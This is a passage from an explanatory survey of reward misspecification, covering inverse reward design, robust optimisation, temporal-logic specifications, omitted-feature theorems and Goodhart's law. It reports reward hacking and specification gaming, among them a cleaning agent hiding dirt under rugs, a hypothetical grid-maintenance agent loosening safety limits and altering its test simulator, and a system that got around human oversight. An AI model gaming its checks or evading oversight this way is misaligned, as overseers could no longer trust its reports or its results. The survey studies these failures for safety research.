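The main experiment had four versions. In the two simpler ones, the robot had explicit features for each terrain, and the experimenters drew the written reward at random. One of these tested the forgotten lava described above, and the other tested a proxy that stops working. In the proxy test, two sensors each reported the terrain and always agreed on the design map, but on the new map one reported lava as the target and the other reported it as grass. A literal robot may head for the false target if its reward relies on the wrong sensor. Inverse reward design leaves it uncertain which sensor Alice meant to rely on, so the cautious robot goes to a target on which both agree.

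The two harder versions had no feature for lava. The robot observed 50 numbers for each cell, drawn from a distribution that depended on the terrain. The designer's values were +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. In one version, the experimenters fitted a linear formula for these values to 1,000 examples. In the other, they trained a classifier to label each cell as dirt, grass or target, and assigned each label its value.

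The experimenters measured the share of runs in which the robot entered a lava cell and reported it in a bar chart without exact figures. The cautious robot avoided lava reliably in the simpler versions, and the pattern was similar with the fitted formula. All the methods did much worse with the classifier. The classifier had to label each lava cell as dirt, grass or target, and there was a fair chance that it would label at least one as a target.

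A robot that never left its starting cell would have had a perfect score on this measure. The results do not show how many targets the cautious robot missed or how far it drove to avoid lava.

### What the method needs

If lava produces the same readings as dirt, every candidate reward gives them the same value, so caution doesn't help. The spacecraft's battery raised the same problem because its charge was missing from the state.

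Even readings that distinguish lava may not be enough. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of describing terrain by its red, green and blue values. In their pictures lava is red, grass is green and the target is yellow, which on a screen is red plus green. Under any weighted sum of the three values, the target is therefore worth roughly as much as lava and grass together. If both are bad, the target must be bad too. No candidate of this form matches what Alice wants, so the calculation cannot find one.

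The robot's route also depends on the prior. If no candidate treats lava as harmful, the worst score for crossing is −2 and the robot crosses. It would make an enormous detour around a single cell if a candidate scored lava at −1,000. Worst-case planning also ignores how likely each candidate is. A candidate with a posterior probability of 1% has a 63% chance of appearing in a sample of 100, and if it appears, it counts as much as any other, so two runs on the same map can take different routes.

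The method also assumes that the designer's reward worked reasonably well on the design map, though it allows for random mistakes. This suits rewards tuned by trial and error, like those of the driving teams in the last section. But if Alice carelessly wrote a reward that sent the robot across the lawn and didn't check it, the robot in the example would calculate an 88% probability that she doesn't mind grass. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left systematic errors of this kind, and tests with real designers, to later work.

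The method can also make a robot too cautious, so that it avoids anything new, even what the method's inventors call "a giant pot of gold". In the table, the detour saves 14 points if lava is harmful but loses 26 if it is valuable. The inventors expected to solve this by using the posterior to decide what to ask the designer.

### Asking the designer

*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a program that buys airline tickets. Alice would pay $5 to avoid a stop and $3 to avoid flying overnight. She first penalizes only price, sees the program choose a $6 flight with a stop, and adds a penalty for stops. The program then picks the $7 nonstop flight she wants, so she stops there. But she forgot to penalize overnight flights, and the program later buys one because it is cheaper.

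Plain inverse reward design leaves uncertainty about how Alice values overnight flights, because her reward reveals only which flight was best. To reduce that uncertainty, the program asks her to compare two rewards that ignore stops and would pick flights that were not the best. One would pick a $6 overnight flight and the other an $8 daytime flight. She prefers the second, and this shows that she would pay more than $2 to avoid a night flight.

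In the experiments, the program chose among a million candidate rewards, either for flights with 20 features each or for a 10-by-10 grid of hot and cold objects. After as few as five answers, small questions gave better results in new environments than plain inverse reward design, even when the questions were chosen at random. Choosing informative questions helped further. But the answers were simulated, with no people involved, using the same probability formula that the program used to interpret them. The program therefore had an accurate model of its designer, which it would not have with a real person.

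The questions also cover only options that exist in the design environment. Overnight flights were available there, though Alice had never had to think about them. Asking which behaviour she prefers on a map without lava, however, cannot reveal her opinion of lava.

### A separate reward for each environment

The obvious response is to design on more maps, but this makes the designer's job harder. A change that corrects the robot's behaviour on one map often spoils it on another. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let the designer write a separate reward for each environment instead. The robot treats each one as evidence about a single intended reward and multiplies the likelihoods:

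P(w | u₁, …, uₙ) ∝ P(u₁ | w) × … × P(uₙ | w) × P(w).

Suppose Alice writes a second reward, for a map that contains lava and has the two routes in the table of scores above, and this reward sends the robot around the lava. If she again chooses between two rewards, one for each route, the probability that she chooses this one is almost 100% if lava is harmful, 0.25% if it is harmless, and practically zero if it is valuable. This one map raises the probability that lava is harmful from 33% to 99.8%, but any number of maps without lava would have left it at 33%.

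Ratner and colleagues tested the method on people recruited online, who set the weights with sliders. Thirty of them designed rewards for five grid worlds, and another sixty designed rewards for a simulated robot arm that had to keep a suitable distance from a person, a vase and a table. On average, writing a separate reward for each environment took 51.4% less time than writing one reward for all of them, and led to 69.8% less regret (the shortfall from the best possible score) in environments the participants had not seen.

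Further studies found smaller benefits, averaging 25.7% for time and 43.6% for regret. The method helped most when each environment contained three or four of the five terrain types. With only two types, the trade-offs were trivial, and with all five, each environment was as hard to design for as the whole set. The participants had an easier task than real designers because the experimenters showed them the route to produce.

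Later in 2018, Ratner presented the idea in *Cost Function Design for Planning in Robotic Systems* at a NASA workshop on autonomy for future science missions, with a separate cost function for each kind of terrain and weather. A rover on another planet may well reach ground that nobody has designed for. The combined reward would not make it cautious there, because the rover plans with the average of the posterior. The table of scores shows that a robot that plans this way crosses the lava unless one of the design environments contained some.

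### Searching for environments that break the reward

Someone therefore has to think of putting lava on a design map. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) automates part of this job. The system starts with a large pool of simulated environments and the designer's current reward. It calculates which environment would provide the most information about the intended reward, then shows the designer how the robot would behave there. The designer revises the reward, and the process repeats.

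The system measures how much it would learn from a map by the expected fall in entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. If lava is equally likely to be harmful, harmless or valuable, the entropy is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. On a map with the two routes in the table, Alice will send the robot around the lava if it is harmful, which leaves no uncertainty, and across it if it is harmless or valuable, which leaves 1 bit. The expected fall is about 0.92 bits. The system would learn nothing about lava from a map without any, however complicated the map is.

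He and Dragan tested the system on a simulated car that had to merge into the left lane among other cars and traffic cones. The car's reward had six weighted terms. With simulated designers, the system led to better rewards than choosing environments at random or choosing those with the closest obstacles. One environment it proposed was a nearly empty road with two other cars, which an engineer looking for hard cases might have skipped, but the current reward made the car crash there.

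The researchers also ran a study with 14 robotics experts from their own institution. The experts' rewards caused the fewest violations, such as collisions and leaving the road, when the system chose the environments. In some of the environments that experts rated as the worst failures, the car broke none of the study's seven rules. In several of these, it narrowly avoided a collision. A search for broken rules alone would have missed these failures.

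The system can only propose what its pool contains. He and Dragan write that it works best when the pool covers every situation the robot will meet in use, and that otherwise the robot may fail in unexpected ways. If nobody has built lava into the simulator, the search will not find it. The method still makes the designer's task considerably easier, because the designer has to include lava among the possibilities rather than give it the right weight.

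### Worst-case planning in 2026

The engineering in the 2017 and 2018 experiments is now dated. They used small maps or simple choices, mostly with rewards that were weighted sums, and the robot had to plan again for each of a large number of candidate rewards. Researchers are still working on planning for the worst plausible reward, and current methods apply it to policies that neural networks learn.

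In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) start from a written reward and a reference policy, an existing way of doing the task. They assume that the intended reward has a correlation of r with the written one over the situations the reference policy visits. The agent then learns the policy that does best under the worst-case reward consistent with that assumption.

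The calculation leads to a simple guarantee. Scale both rewards so that under the reference policy they have a standard deviation of 1 and the written reward has an average of 0. Let A be the new policy's average written reward, and let D measure how far its mix of situations and actions departs from the reference policy's (the chi-squared divergence). The new policy then improves on the reference policy, by the intended reward, by at least

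rA − √(1 − r²) × √(D − A²).

For example, suppose a policy has A = 1 and D = 2. If r is 0.8, the policy is certain to be better than the reference policy by at least 0.2. If r is 0.6, the bound is −0.2, so the policy could be worse. The same policy and written reward may be safe or unsafe depending on r, a correlation that somebody has to estimate.

The guarantee covers only policies that keep to situations the reference policy visits. Elsewhere, the assumption about correlation doesn't constrain the reward, so the worst case can be arbitrarily bad. The same reasoning kept the robot off the lava, and here too it has the drawback of ruling out a pot of gold that the reference policy never reached. Across five test environments, the method achieved better worst-case returns than an earlier one that optimises a single written reward while penalising departures from the reference policy.

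*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) describes a gentler method, meant to weaken the agent's learning wherever the written reward is likely to be far from the intended one.

### Carrying a person's intent into new settings

None of the methods so far gives the robot any knowledge of what lava is. Most people have never touched lava, but they know enough about it to stay away. *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) uses a language model to supply this kind of knowledge.

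In this setting, a person teaches a robot arm by demonstration instead of writing a reward. If the person packs a paintbrush in a bag for an art class, the robot learns a reward for packing paintbrushes, which is useless when the table holds modelling clay and a toothbrush instead. GIFT first has a language model compare the person's demonstrations with other ways of moving the objects and describe the intent behind them, such as "pack art supplies". Later, the model uses that description to match each new object to one from training that serves the same purpose, or labels it a distractor. The clay is treated as a paintbrush and the toothbrush as a distractor, while the learned reward stays the same.

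The experimenters used GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, on four simulated tasks with more than 50 objects. They measured how often the reward picked the behaviour in a pair that a person would prefer. GIFT beat the next best method by 20% on packing a backpack and filling a drawer, and by 7% on two simpler tasks, placing a mug and sweeping up a spill. The other methods matched objects by appearance, by the wording of their descriptions, or by prompting the language model without stating the intent. Matching by appearance and matching by wording both tended to confuse paintbrushes with toothbrushes. GIFT also favoured the right objects in the two tasks tested on a physical arm.

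Amin and colleagues prove that matching an object to a similar one can change its reward only slightly. If the reward changes by at most L for each unit of dissimilarity, the error along a path is at most L times the total dissimilarity. But they measure this error against what the learned reward would have given the new object directly, which was already unreliable, so the bound does not limit the difference from what the person wants. The proof also assumes a graded measure of similarity, but the version they tested made yes-or-no decisions.

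GIFT can probably handle a new object well if the object has a familiar role. Lava is harder, because a robot that had seen only harmless ground in training would have no dangerous terrain to match it to. If GIFT labeled the lava a distractor, the robot could go straight across it. The language model very likely contains the information that lava destroys robots, but the matching step can't use it to add a new penalty. GIFT also has no measure of its own confidence and always gives an answer. The GIFT paper suggests adding a measure of uncertainty and further questions to the user, as "Inverse Reward Design" did nine years earlier.

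### Task specifications in temporal logic

A quite different approach is to stop describing the task with weights. Littman, Topcu and colleagues (2017) argue in *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* that a reward often has to change when the environment does, even if the task stays the same.

In the paper's main example, a robot must reach a goal without ever entering a bad state, such as bumping into a table. It can take a direct path, which always passes through a bad state for one step and then reaches the goal. Or it can take a careful path, which usually reaches the goal without entering a bad state, but with probability p the robot slips into one and stays there for good. The direct path never does what the designer wants, so the careful path is better whenever p is below 1.

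Suppose the goal is worth 1, each step in a bad state costs r, and each later step counts for 0.8 times as much as the one before. Getting stuck then costs r(1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + …), or 5r. The direct path is worth 0.8 − r and the careful path 0.8(1 − p) − 5pr, so the robot takes the careful path only if

r(1 − 5p) > 0.8p.

When p is 0.1, any penalty above 0.16 works. When p is 0.3, the left-hand side is negative for every positive r, so no penalty works, and a heavier one makes things worse. This happens because the sum counts every step spent in a bad state, while the designer cares only whether the robot ever enters one. If an engineer tuned r on a floor where the robot slips 10% of the time, the robot would behave as intended there but bump into tables on a floor where it slips 30% of the time.

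With temporal logic, a designer can state the task directly, using operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". Here the specification is "no bad state until the goal", and the robot maximises the probability of satisfying it. The robot therefore takes the careful path for every value of p below 1.

Ordinary temporal logic is too strict for a robot that learns from experience. If the task is "always stay in a good state", a robot that slips with probability 0.001 at each step will eventually fail, so its chance of success is 0. The chance is 1 if the robot never slips, but no finite number of trials can establish that. Littman and colleagues therefore gave each operator a time window that closes with a small fixed probability at every step. If that probability is 0.1, the chance of success is about 99% with the rare slips and 100% without them, so a small error in the robot's estimate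 of how often it slips changes the chance of success only slightly.

A planner can still use standard methods, because software converts the specification into a reward over a larger set of states, which includes a record of whether the robot has already entered a bad state. In the published examples, this increased the number of states in a grid from 25 to 98. One task was to reach a red cell without touching a blue one, and then go to a green cell. The robot went around a wall of blue cells to reach red, then straight through the wall to reach green, because the ban on blue applied only until it reached red. This satisfied the specification, but a designer who thought of blue as dangerous would not have wanted it.

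These specifications are only partly independent of the environment. The same formula works when the layout or the probabilities change, but its terms must still cover everything that matters. "Avoid grass until you reach the target" allows the robot to drive through lava, as Alice's weights did. "Avoid damage until you reach the target" would rule this out, provided the robot can predict that lava causes damage.

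The approach also can't rank actions after the robot enters a bad state, as weights can. The specification has already failed, so backing away from the table scores the same as knocking it over. The designer also still has to choose how quickly the time windows close. If they close fast, a quick route with some risk of failure can score higher than a slow, safe one.

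## What happens to whatever the objective leaves out

The robot in Lavaland crossed the lava because its reward had no term for lava and the shortest route went through it. On another map, the same omission might have done no harm. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) looked for conditions under which an omission is certain to do harm if a system optimises its objective for long enough.

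*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield, compares reward functions to contracts, which routinely leave things out because a complete contract is impossible or too costly to write. It argues that reward functions have gaps for similar reasons, so researchers should plan for a lasting difference between what a system optimises and what people want.

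### Several goods and one budget

In the model, people value several features of the world and always prefer more of each. The features compete because resources are limited and raising any feature uses some of them. Each feature also has a minimum value. The designers give a robot an objective that counts only some of the features, using any formula in which the score rises with each counted feature. The robot then changes the world gradually, always staying within the resource limit, and its score approaches the highest possible.

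The first result is that if the world settles into a final state, every omitted feature is at its lowest possible value. If one were higher, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise a feature the objective includes. This would increase the robot's score, so the state would not be final.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that such a state "may not even be suboptimal", since people might gain more from the counted features than they lose from the omitted ones. Their main theorem adds two conditions that make harm certain. First, moving the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or bad. Second, at least one omitted feature must be able to fall low enough. If the first condition holds, optimisation will end below any given level of value, however poor, provided that feature's minimum is low enough.

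For example, suppose a budget of 10 covers two goods, x and y. The objective counts only x, but people value the pair at ln x + ln y, so each extra unit of a good is worth less than the one before. Both goods start at 3, which leaves 4 units of the budget unspent.

| State (x, y) | Score | True value |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 3 | ln 9 = 2.20 |
| (7, 3) | 7 | ln 21 = 3.04 |
| (8, 2) | 8 | ln 16 = 2.77 |
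| (9, 1) | 9 | ln 9 = 2.20 |
| (9.9, 0.1) | 9.9 | ln 0.99 = −0.01 |
| (9.99, 0.01) | 9.99 | ln 0.0999 = −2.30 |

The robot first uses the spare resources, and the score and the true value rise together until it reaches (7, 3). After that it can raise x only by taking from y, and the true value falls. At (9, 1) people are back where they started, and every further step leaves them worse off than if they had never switched the robot on. Early success is no evidence that the objective is safe to push further, because even at (8, 2), where the robot is already doing damage, people are still better off than at the start.

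The example also shows how the main proof works. Among feasible states with a value of at least ln 9, (9, 1) has the highest score. The robot can score higher than 9 by taking a little more from y, but the value must then fall below ln 9. In general, the first condition guarantees that the states with at least a given value include one with the highest score. From that state, the robot can raise the score further by reducing an omitted feature, unless that feature is already at its minimum.

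### When the assumptions hold

The theorem assumes that the goods draw on shared resources and that more of one always leaves less for the others. Contrails fit this assumption, since avoiding them can take extra fuel. But some goods support each other, and the theorem excludes these cases. A bakery's software might count loaves and leave out the bakers' sleep, yet it would still protect their sleep to some extent because exhausted bakers make fewer loaves. The conflict returns once the bakers have slept enough that another hour would not produce more bread.

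People also have to care more about a good as it becomes scarce. If the true value in the example were x + y, moving units from y to x would never reduce it. The robot could go all the way to (10, 0), raising the value from 6 to 10. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define a feature's sensitivity as the value added by a small increase in the feature, divided by the resources that increase uses. Their first condition holds when each feature's sensitivity falls towards zero as the feature grows, provided that value and resource use are both sums over separate features and that raising a feature always uses resources at or above some minimum rate.

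The objective causes harm only if the optimiser is strong enough to get past the harmless stage. A robot that could not find a way to take from y would stop at (7, 3), and its owners would be happy with it. If they later installed better software but kept the same objective, they could lose everything they had gained.

Finally, the floor on y has to be low. If a law forbids y to fall below 2, the robot stops at (8, 2) and people are still better off than at the start. With a floor of 0.5, it stops at (9.5, 0.5), where the value is only 1.56. Laws on working hours and pollution set floors of this kind, and physical limits can too. But legislators can protect only what they have thought of, so they too will miss some of what the objective leaves out.

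In the paper's own example, a floor at zero keeps the loss far below the unlimited losses in the theorem. A recommender system affects advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. The true value is the sum of all four, and their squares can add up to at most 100, but the objective counts only revenue and engagement. Pushing diversity below zero would use up resources instead of freeing them, so the system gains nothing by doing it. It ends with revenue and engagement at about 7.07 each and the other two at zero, for a total of 14.1. If it started with revenue and engagement at 0.5 each and diversity and well-being at 7 each, the total would fall from 15 to 14.1.

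### Leaving things alone or checking often

One remedy is for the robot to keep every feature the objective doesn't mention unchanged. In the example, y stays at 3, so the robot raises x to 7 and has to stop. Any gain in its score is then a real gain. This is difficult because the robot must avoid affecting a large set of things that nobody has listed for it. The method also falls short of the best state, (5, 5), which is worth ln 25.

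The other remedy is for the designer to check the state of the world at regular intervals and either give the robot a new objective or turn it off. This does not help against the worst possible robot, which could ruin y for a tiny gain in x before the first check. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient robot, one that lowers an omitted feature only as far as needed to raise a counted one. The designer should then have it count the features that currently have the highest sensitivity.

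At (7, 3), the sensitivity of x is 1/7 and that of y is 1/3, so the designer should tell the robot to count y instead. Suppose the robot moves one unit an hour. After two hours it reaches (5, 5), and a designer who checks every hour can stop it there. A designer who comes back after six hours finds (1, 9), which is worth only ln 9. The guarantee holds only if someone checks often enough for the speed at which the robot changes the world, a point Wiener had made about the bottle factory.

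If the remedies are combined, the process ends in the best possible state. Each time, the designer has the robot trade off the most and least sensitive features while holding all the others fixed. This result assumes that the designer can judge how much every feature matters at each check, including the ones missing from the objective.

### How much a safe objective would have to specify

The theorem starts from a list of features and removes some of them. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much information a designer would have to provide to make an objective safe, without starting from such a list.

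In their model, the designer's preferences are a true reward, which gives every outcome a value between −1 and 1. The designer sends the agent information about these preferences without knowing which environment the agent will face, and the agent's proxy reward is based on that information. The environment sets the probability of each outcome under each policy. The agent learns exactly how the environment works and picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. The reward is "consequentialist", meaning it depends only on the outcome, not on how the agent brought it about.

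Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe using two baselines. The first is the best result a policy can achieve if it is chosen without any information about the environment or people's preferences. For instance, a humanoid robot with an untrained network falls over and lies there. The second is the average result when a very capable agent maximises a reward unrelated to what people want. Such an agent might rearrange the whole world, and a random rearrangement would almost certainly be terrible. A catastrophe is any result below a threshold between these baselines. Formally, a result only slightly worse than a useless robot could count, but the paper is concerned with much worse ones.

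The main result is that a proxy reward that keeps expected performance at or above the threshold must contain at least

D/p

bits of information about the true reward. Here p measures how attainable outcomes are. For each outcome, take the highest probability with which a capable agent could bring it about, averaged over possible environments; p is the largest of these averages. D depends on the threshold V and on W, which is the second baseline plus half the standard deviation of its results:

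D = V log₂(V/W) + (1 − V) log₂((1 − V)/(1 − W)).

Suppose V is 0.5 and W is 0.01, so D is about 2.3 bits. If p is one in a million, the designer must provide at least 2.3 million bits, or about 290 kilobytes, which is easy. If p is one in a trillion, the minimum is about 290 gigabytes. Making W ten times smaller raises D only to about 4.0 bits, so attainability matters far more in this example.

The model divides by p because the designer must fix the objective before she knows which outcomes will be possible. If she knew the environment, she could identify one safe outcome that the agent could reach. Because she doesn't, she needs something like a long list of alternatives, so that whichever outcomes turn out to be possible, the one with the highest proxy reward is likely to be safe.

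Marklund and colleagues give the example of an agent that maintains the software of a power grid. Its proxy reward counts outages and checks that the code passes simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit, so the agent loosens the limits. It then alters the simulator so that the code still passes. Together, these changes could lead to a catastrophic blackout. A designer could rule out this trick once she knew about it, but they argue that there are too many possible tricks to list.

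The paper also proves a result in the other direction, which it calls "Goldilocks' Law". It considers limiting the agent's optimisation with a penalty for departing from the uninformed policies. However little information the designer can provide, some combination of proxy reward and penalty does better than the first baseline, provided the uninformed policies are not all equally good. The proof does not give a way to find the right penalty, and the gain may be tiny.

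### Where the bound may not apply

The main theorem assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so an agent that learns one outcome is bad learns nothing about any other. But people's preferences about different outcomes are related. Someone who hates a blackout on Monday will hate one on Tuesday. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of outcomes that all have the same value, and redefine p as the chance of reaching a group. They argue that this helps little, because if one outcome in a group is out of reach, similar ones probably are too.

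That seems doubtful for broad groups. "The lights stay on" covers a vast number of outcomes, and a capable agent could bring about at least one of them in almost any environment. With p at 0.9, the minimum in the example falls to 2.6 bits. But the group also includes outcomes in which the agent has done something dreadful to keep the lights on, so it does not have a single value. The main question is whether any groups of outcomes are both broad enough to be attainable and uniform enough to be safe. The paper leaves most of this question to later work.

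The paper's estimate of the amount of information is also loose. A full record of everything a coding agent observes might take terabytes, and the paper multiplies this by the millions or billions of outcomes that a list of alternatives might need. But describing one outcome completely usually takes far more information than picking out a safe one. The two amounts are similar only if safe outcomes are almost unimaginably rare.

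The theorem covers objectives that people write by hand and those that a system learns from human judgments, but only if they stay fixed. It does not cover objectives that reward an agent for its actions directly, such as imitating a person. It also does not directly cover systems that developers train for a limited time and then deploy without further learning, as with many current language models. These systems do not explicitly maximise a reward once deployed, though the paper notes that some researchers worry they may behave as if they did.

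### More capable agents under the same reward

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) used small neural networks to test whether the damage starts at a level of ability that real systems reach, which cannot be determined from a theorem about unlimited optimisation. They trained agents on nine flawed proxy rewards in four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, setting pandemic restrictions, giving insulin to a diabetic patient and playing the Atari game Riverraid. For each task they also wrote a "true" reward, which they used only to judge the results. They then enlarged the agents' networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the task.

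In five of the nine cases, larger networks led to a lower true reward. In four of those, the drop was sudden and the agent's behaviour became qualitatively different. In one traffic task, a car had to join a busy highway from a ramp. The true reward penalised long journeys, but the proxy rewarded a high average speed. Smaller networks merged the car, which slowed the other cars a little, while larger ones stopped it on the ramp.

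Suppose the objective is to maximise average speed, and 19 cars are on the highway while one is on the ramp. If the car on the ramp merges, all 20 travel at 18 metres per second. If it stops and never merges, its passenger doesn't get home, but the other 19 cars travel at 20 metres per second and the average across all 20 rises to 19.

Wrong weights did less damage than missing or substituted quantities. True reward fell as the networks grew for only one of the four proxies that counted the right things with the wrong weights, but for four of the five that measured something different or only part of the road. The spacecraft fits this pattern, since the wrong weight on time did little harm and the missing battery term was fatal, but nine cases are too few to establish a rule. One of the wrong weights that seemed harmless, in Riverraid, did harm when the agent trained for longer.

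Pan and colleagues varied more than network size. In a traffic task, they let the agent choose its acceleration more finely, and the true reward fell while the proxy reward stayed about the same. In the pandemic task, the agent's true reward fell slightly when it received more test results. New options and better information can therefore worsen results even when the objective stays the same.

Whether some of these results are failures depends on the choice of true reward. The larger pandemic agents imposed restrictions earlier and kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. They counted as misaligned because early restrictions are politically damaging, yet many people would prefer their policy. The larger insulin agents reduced the patient's medical risk but gave more insulin, which raised the expected cost of treatment. Pan and colleagues priced an emergency visit at $1,350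 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so one visit costs as much as about 4,200 units. A patient with good insurance might well choose the safer treatment.

In most cases, the proxy and the true reward were strongly correlated, even after training, so a designer who checked the correlation beforehand would have found little to worry about. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect harmful agents by comparing their actions with those of a trusted one, but each detector did poorly on at least one task. One ranked a harmful agent above a harmless one 88% of the time in the pandemic task but only 57% of the time in one of the traffic tasks, compared with 50% for guessing.

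### A robot that covers the dirt

*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) reports an experiment with a robot in a world of 25 cells, four of them dirty, and a bin. The robot can carry dirt to the bin one piece at a time, or it can cover the dirt with a rug. The proxy reward counts the cells where the sensor detects no dirt, and the true reward counts deliveries to the bin. Both actions use up the run's 40 steps, and a delivery takes many more of them than laying a rug does.

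An agent trained on the proxy scored 23 out of a possible 24 but delivered nothing. Twenty cells looked clean at the start and the agent covered two pieces, so it must have picked up a third without taking it to the bin. The paper's tally lists a gain of only two, which does not fit a final score of 23.

A second agent received a penalty each time it covered dirt and whenever it ended a run still holding some. It also scored 23 but delivered two pieces and covered none. Osei says the penalty eliminated the gaming, which slightly overstates the result because the agent was still holding a third piece at the end. The penalty was also not the only difference between the agents, since the second trained for 800 episodes instead of 500 and learned partly from demonstrations of honest cleaning.

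Osei proves that in this world

gain in proxy score = deliveries + penalised acts.

If a rule limits penalised acts to K, deliveries can therefore fall short of the gain in score by at most K. This guarantee is unusually firm, but it depends on knowing every way to fool the sensor. The equation would no longer hold if the robot later acquired a brush and could paint over the dirt, which Osei did not test. Both agents also had networks of the same size, so the experiment does not show how an agent's ability affects gaming.

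### Unexpected solutions, good and bad

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of learning systems that surprised the people who built or studied them. In 16 cases, the researchers involved told the story for the first time. One system got around human oversight in a physical manipulation task, and another used drug-induced hallucinations inside a video game to fake success.

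The collection mostly excludes tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, so these surprises generally arose during other work. This makes it good evidence that such behaviour turns up in many branches of machine learning without anyone looking for it. But Dharna and colleagues chose the 26 stories because they were surprising, so the collection cannot show how common the behaviour is. They also argue that the broad abilities of modern generative models can make these failures worse.

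Some of the surprises were welcome. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that spectators took for an operator's mistake. Players learn early to make this kind of move on the third or fourth line from the edge, but AlphaGo played it on the fifth, and it helped win the game. Dharna and colleagues argue that the same search for reward produces both discoveries and exploits. In a game of Go, winning is the whole objective, so the objective leaves out nothing of value and any gain in playing strength is an improvement.

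### Goodhart's law and its forms

People often summarise these failures as Goodhart's law. In a 1975 paper on monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a pattern found in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The more familiar version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". It came from Keith Hoskin and was popularised by Marilyn Strathern, according to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025).

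The law covers several mechanisms. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law* (2018), by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, distinguishes four:

- Regressional: a proxy is partly noise, so choosing the highest scores also selects for luck. A basketball coach who picks players by height alone will get some who are tall but play badly.
- Extremal: optimisation pushes the world into a region where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds.
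- Causal: an action by the person using the proxy breaks the relationship. The selling algorithm of 6 May 2010 may be an example, if its own sales raised the trading volume it was following.
- Adversarial: someone with different goals breaks the relationship, as when a trader places fake orders to mislead an algorithm.

Only the extremal form depends by definition on changed conditions, and the optimiser can itself cause the change. In the example with two goods, x and the true value rise together while part of the budget is unspent. Once the robot has spent it all, they move in opposite directions, although the budget and people's preferences have not changed. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the extremal form to extrapolating beyond one's data and notes that the sharp change makes it harder to anticipate than the regressional form. The sudden drops in the traffic experiments were equally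 hard to foresee from the behaviour of smaller networks.

The causal form can appear in rewards that a system learns from people. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, gives the example of a reward model that favours long answers because informative answers tend to be long. Selecting for length then produces longer answers that are no better.

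*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects to treating the four forms as one phenomenon. It argues that the regressional form does not seem to be what the original law was about, and that a definition broad enough to include it covers too much. The objection has some merit, because a noisy proxy can remain useful however hard someone optimises it. Suppose the proxy is the goal plus an independent error, the goal and the error both follow bell curves, and the goal's variance is three times the error's. By Majka and El-Mhamdi's formula, if one selects only cases whose proxy score exceeds a very high cut-off, the goal averages about three quarters of that cut-off. As the cut-off rises, the correlation between proxy and goal within the selected group shrinks towards zero, but the goal's average still increases. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this case "benign".

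Optimising an objective is more dangerous when its errors, though rare, can be enormous. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak law, under which further optimisation is useless, from a strong one, under which it does harm. The paper proves that which law applies depends on how likely extreme errors are.

Majka and El-Mhamdi add that it matters whether the proxy's error is linked to the goal. In one of their examples, the largest errors tend to occur where the goal is low. With one choice of settings, the goal averages 1 over all cases but only about 1/400 among those where the proxy exceeds 20. The probabilities stay the same, so selecting for the proxy can be harmful even when conditions have not changed.

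## A utility function written in terms of an outdated picture of the world

A fixed objective can stop working even if the outside world doesn't change and the designers left nothing out. The objective refers to objects in the system's model of the world, and if the system learns a better model, those objects may not appear in it. For example, the spacecraft's old software tracked "fuel", but its new software tracked two propellants instead.

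A model's ontology is the set of kinds of things it treats as existing. Peter de Blanc used the term "ontological crisis" for what happens when an agent adopts a new ontology in which its goal no longer makes sense. The case is theoretical, and the evidence consists of thought experiments, proofs and one very small program.

### Diamond and the discovery of the nucleus

In *Diamond maximizer*, Yudkowsky (2015) asked how to specify an agent that would create as much diamond as possible, given practically unlimited computing power. He chose diamond because it seems to have an exact definition, carbon atoms that are each bonded to four other carbon atoms. A failure therefore couldn't be blamed on a vague word, as it could if the machine's goal were to maximise happiness.

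Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* describes hypothetical designers who know about atoms but not what is inside them. In their agent's model, every atom is a basic object with a type number (6 for carbon) and a list of the atoms it bonds to. The utility function U counts the type-6 objects in a state of this model that bond to exactly four other type-6 objects.

Then the agent learns nuclear physics. Its new model contains protons, neutrons and electrons, and predicts the behaviour of diamonds better than the old one did. But states of the new model contain no type-6 objects, so U is undefined for them. The agent can still predict the possible results of each plan and their probabilities, but it cannot rank its plans because it cannot evaluate the results.

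The result depends on how the programmers handled missing inputs. Wei Dai (2012), in *Ontological Crisis in Humans*, describes a coin-collecting robot whose program crashes when a prankster gives it a model based on particle physics. If the diamond program instead counts zero whenever it finds no type-6 objects, every plan gets the same score. LessWrong's *Ontological crisis* points out that an agent that can no longer make sense of the world would be harmless, but a change in its goals might go unnoticed until it did damage.

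Such a change can come about if the agent still thinks the atomic model might be true. Suppose it gives nuclear models a probability of 99.9% and atomic ones 0.1%, and U returns the same constant c for every nuclear state. The expected utility of a plan is then

0.999c + 0.001 × (diamond expected if the atomic model is true).

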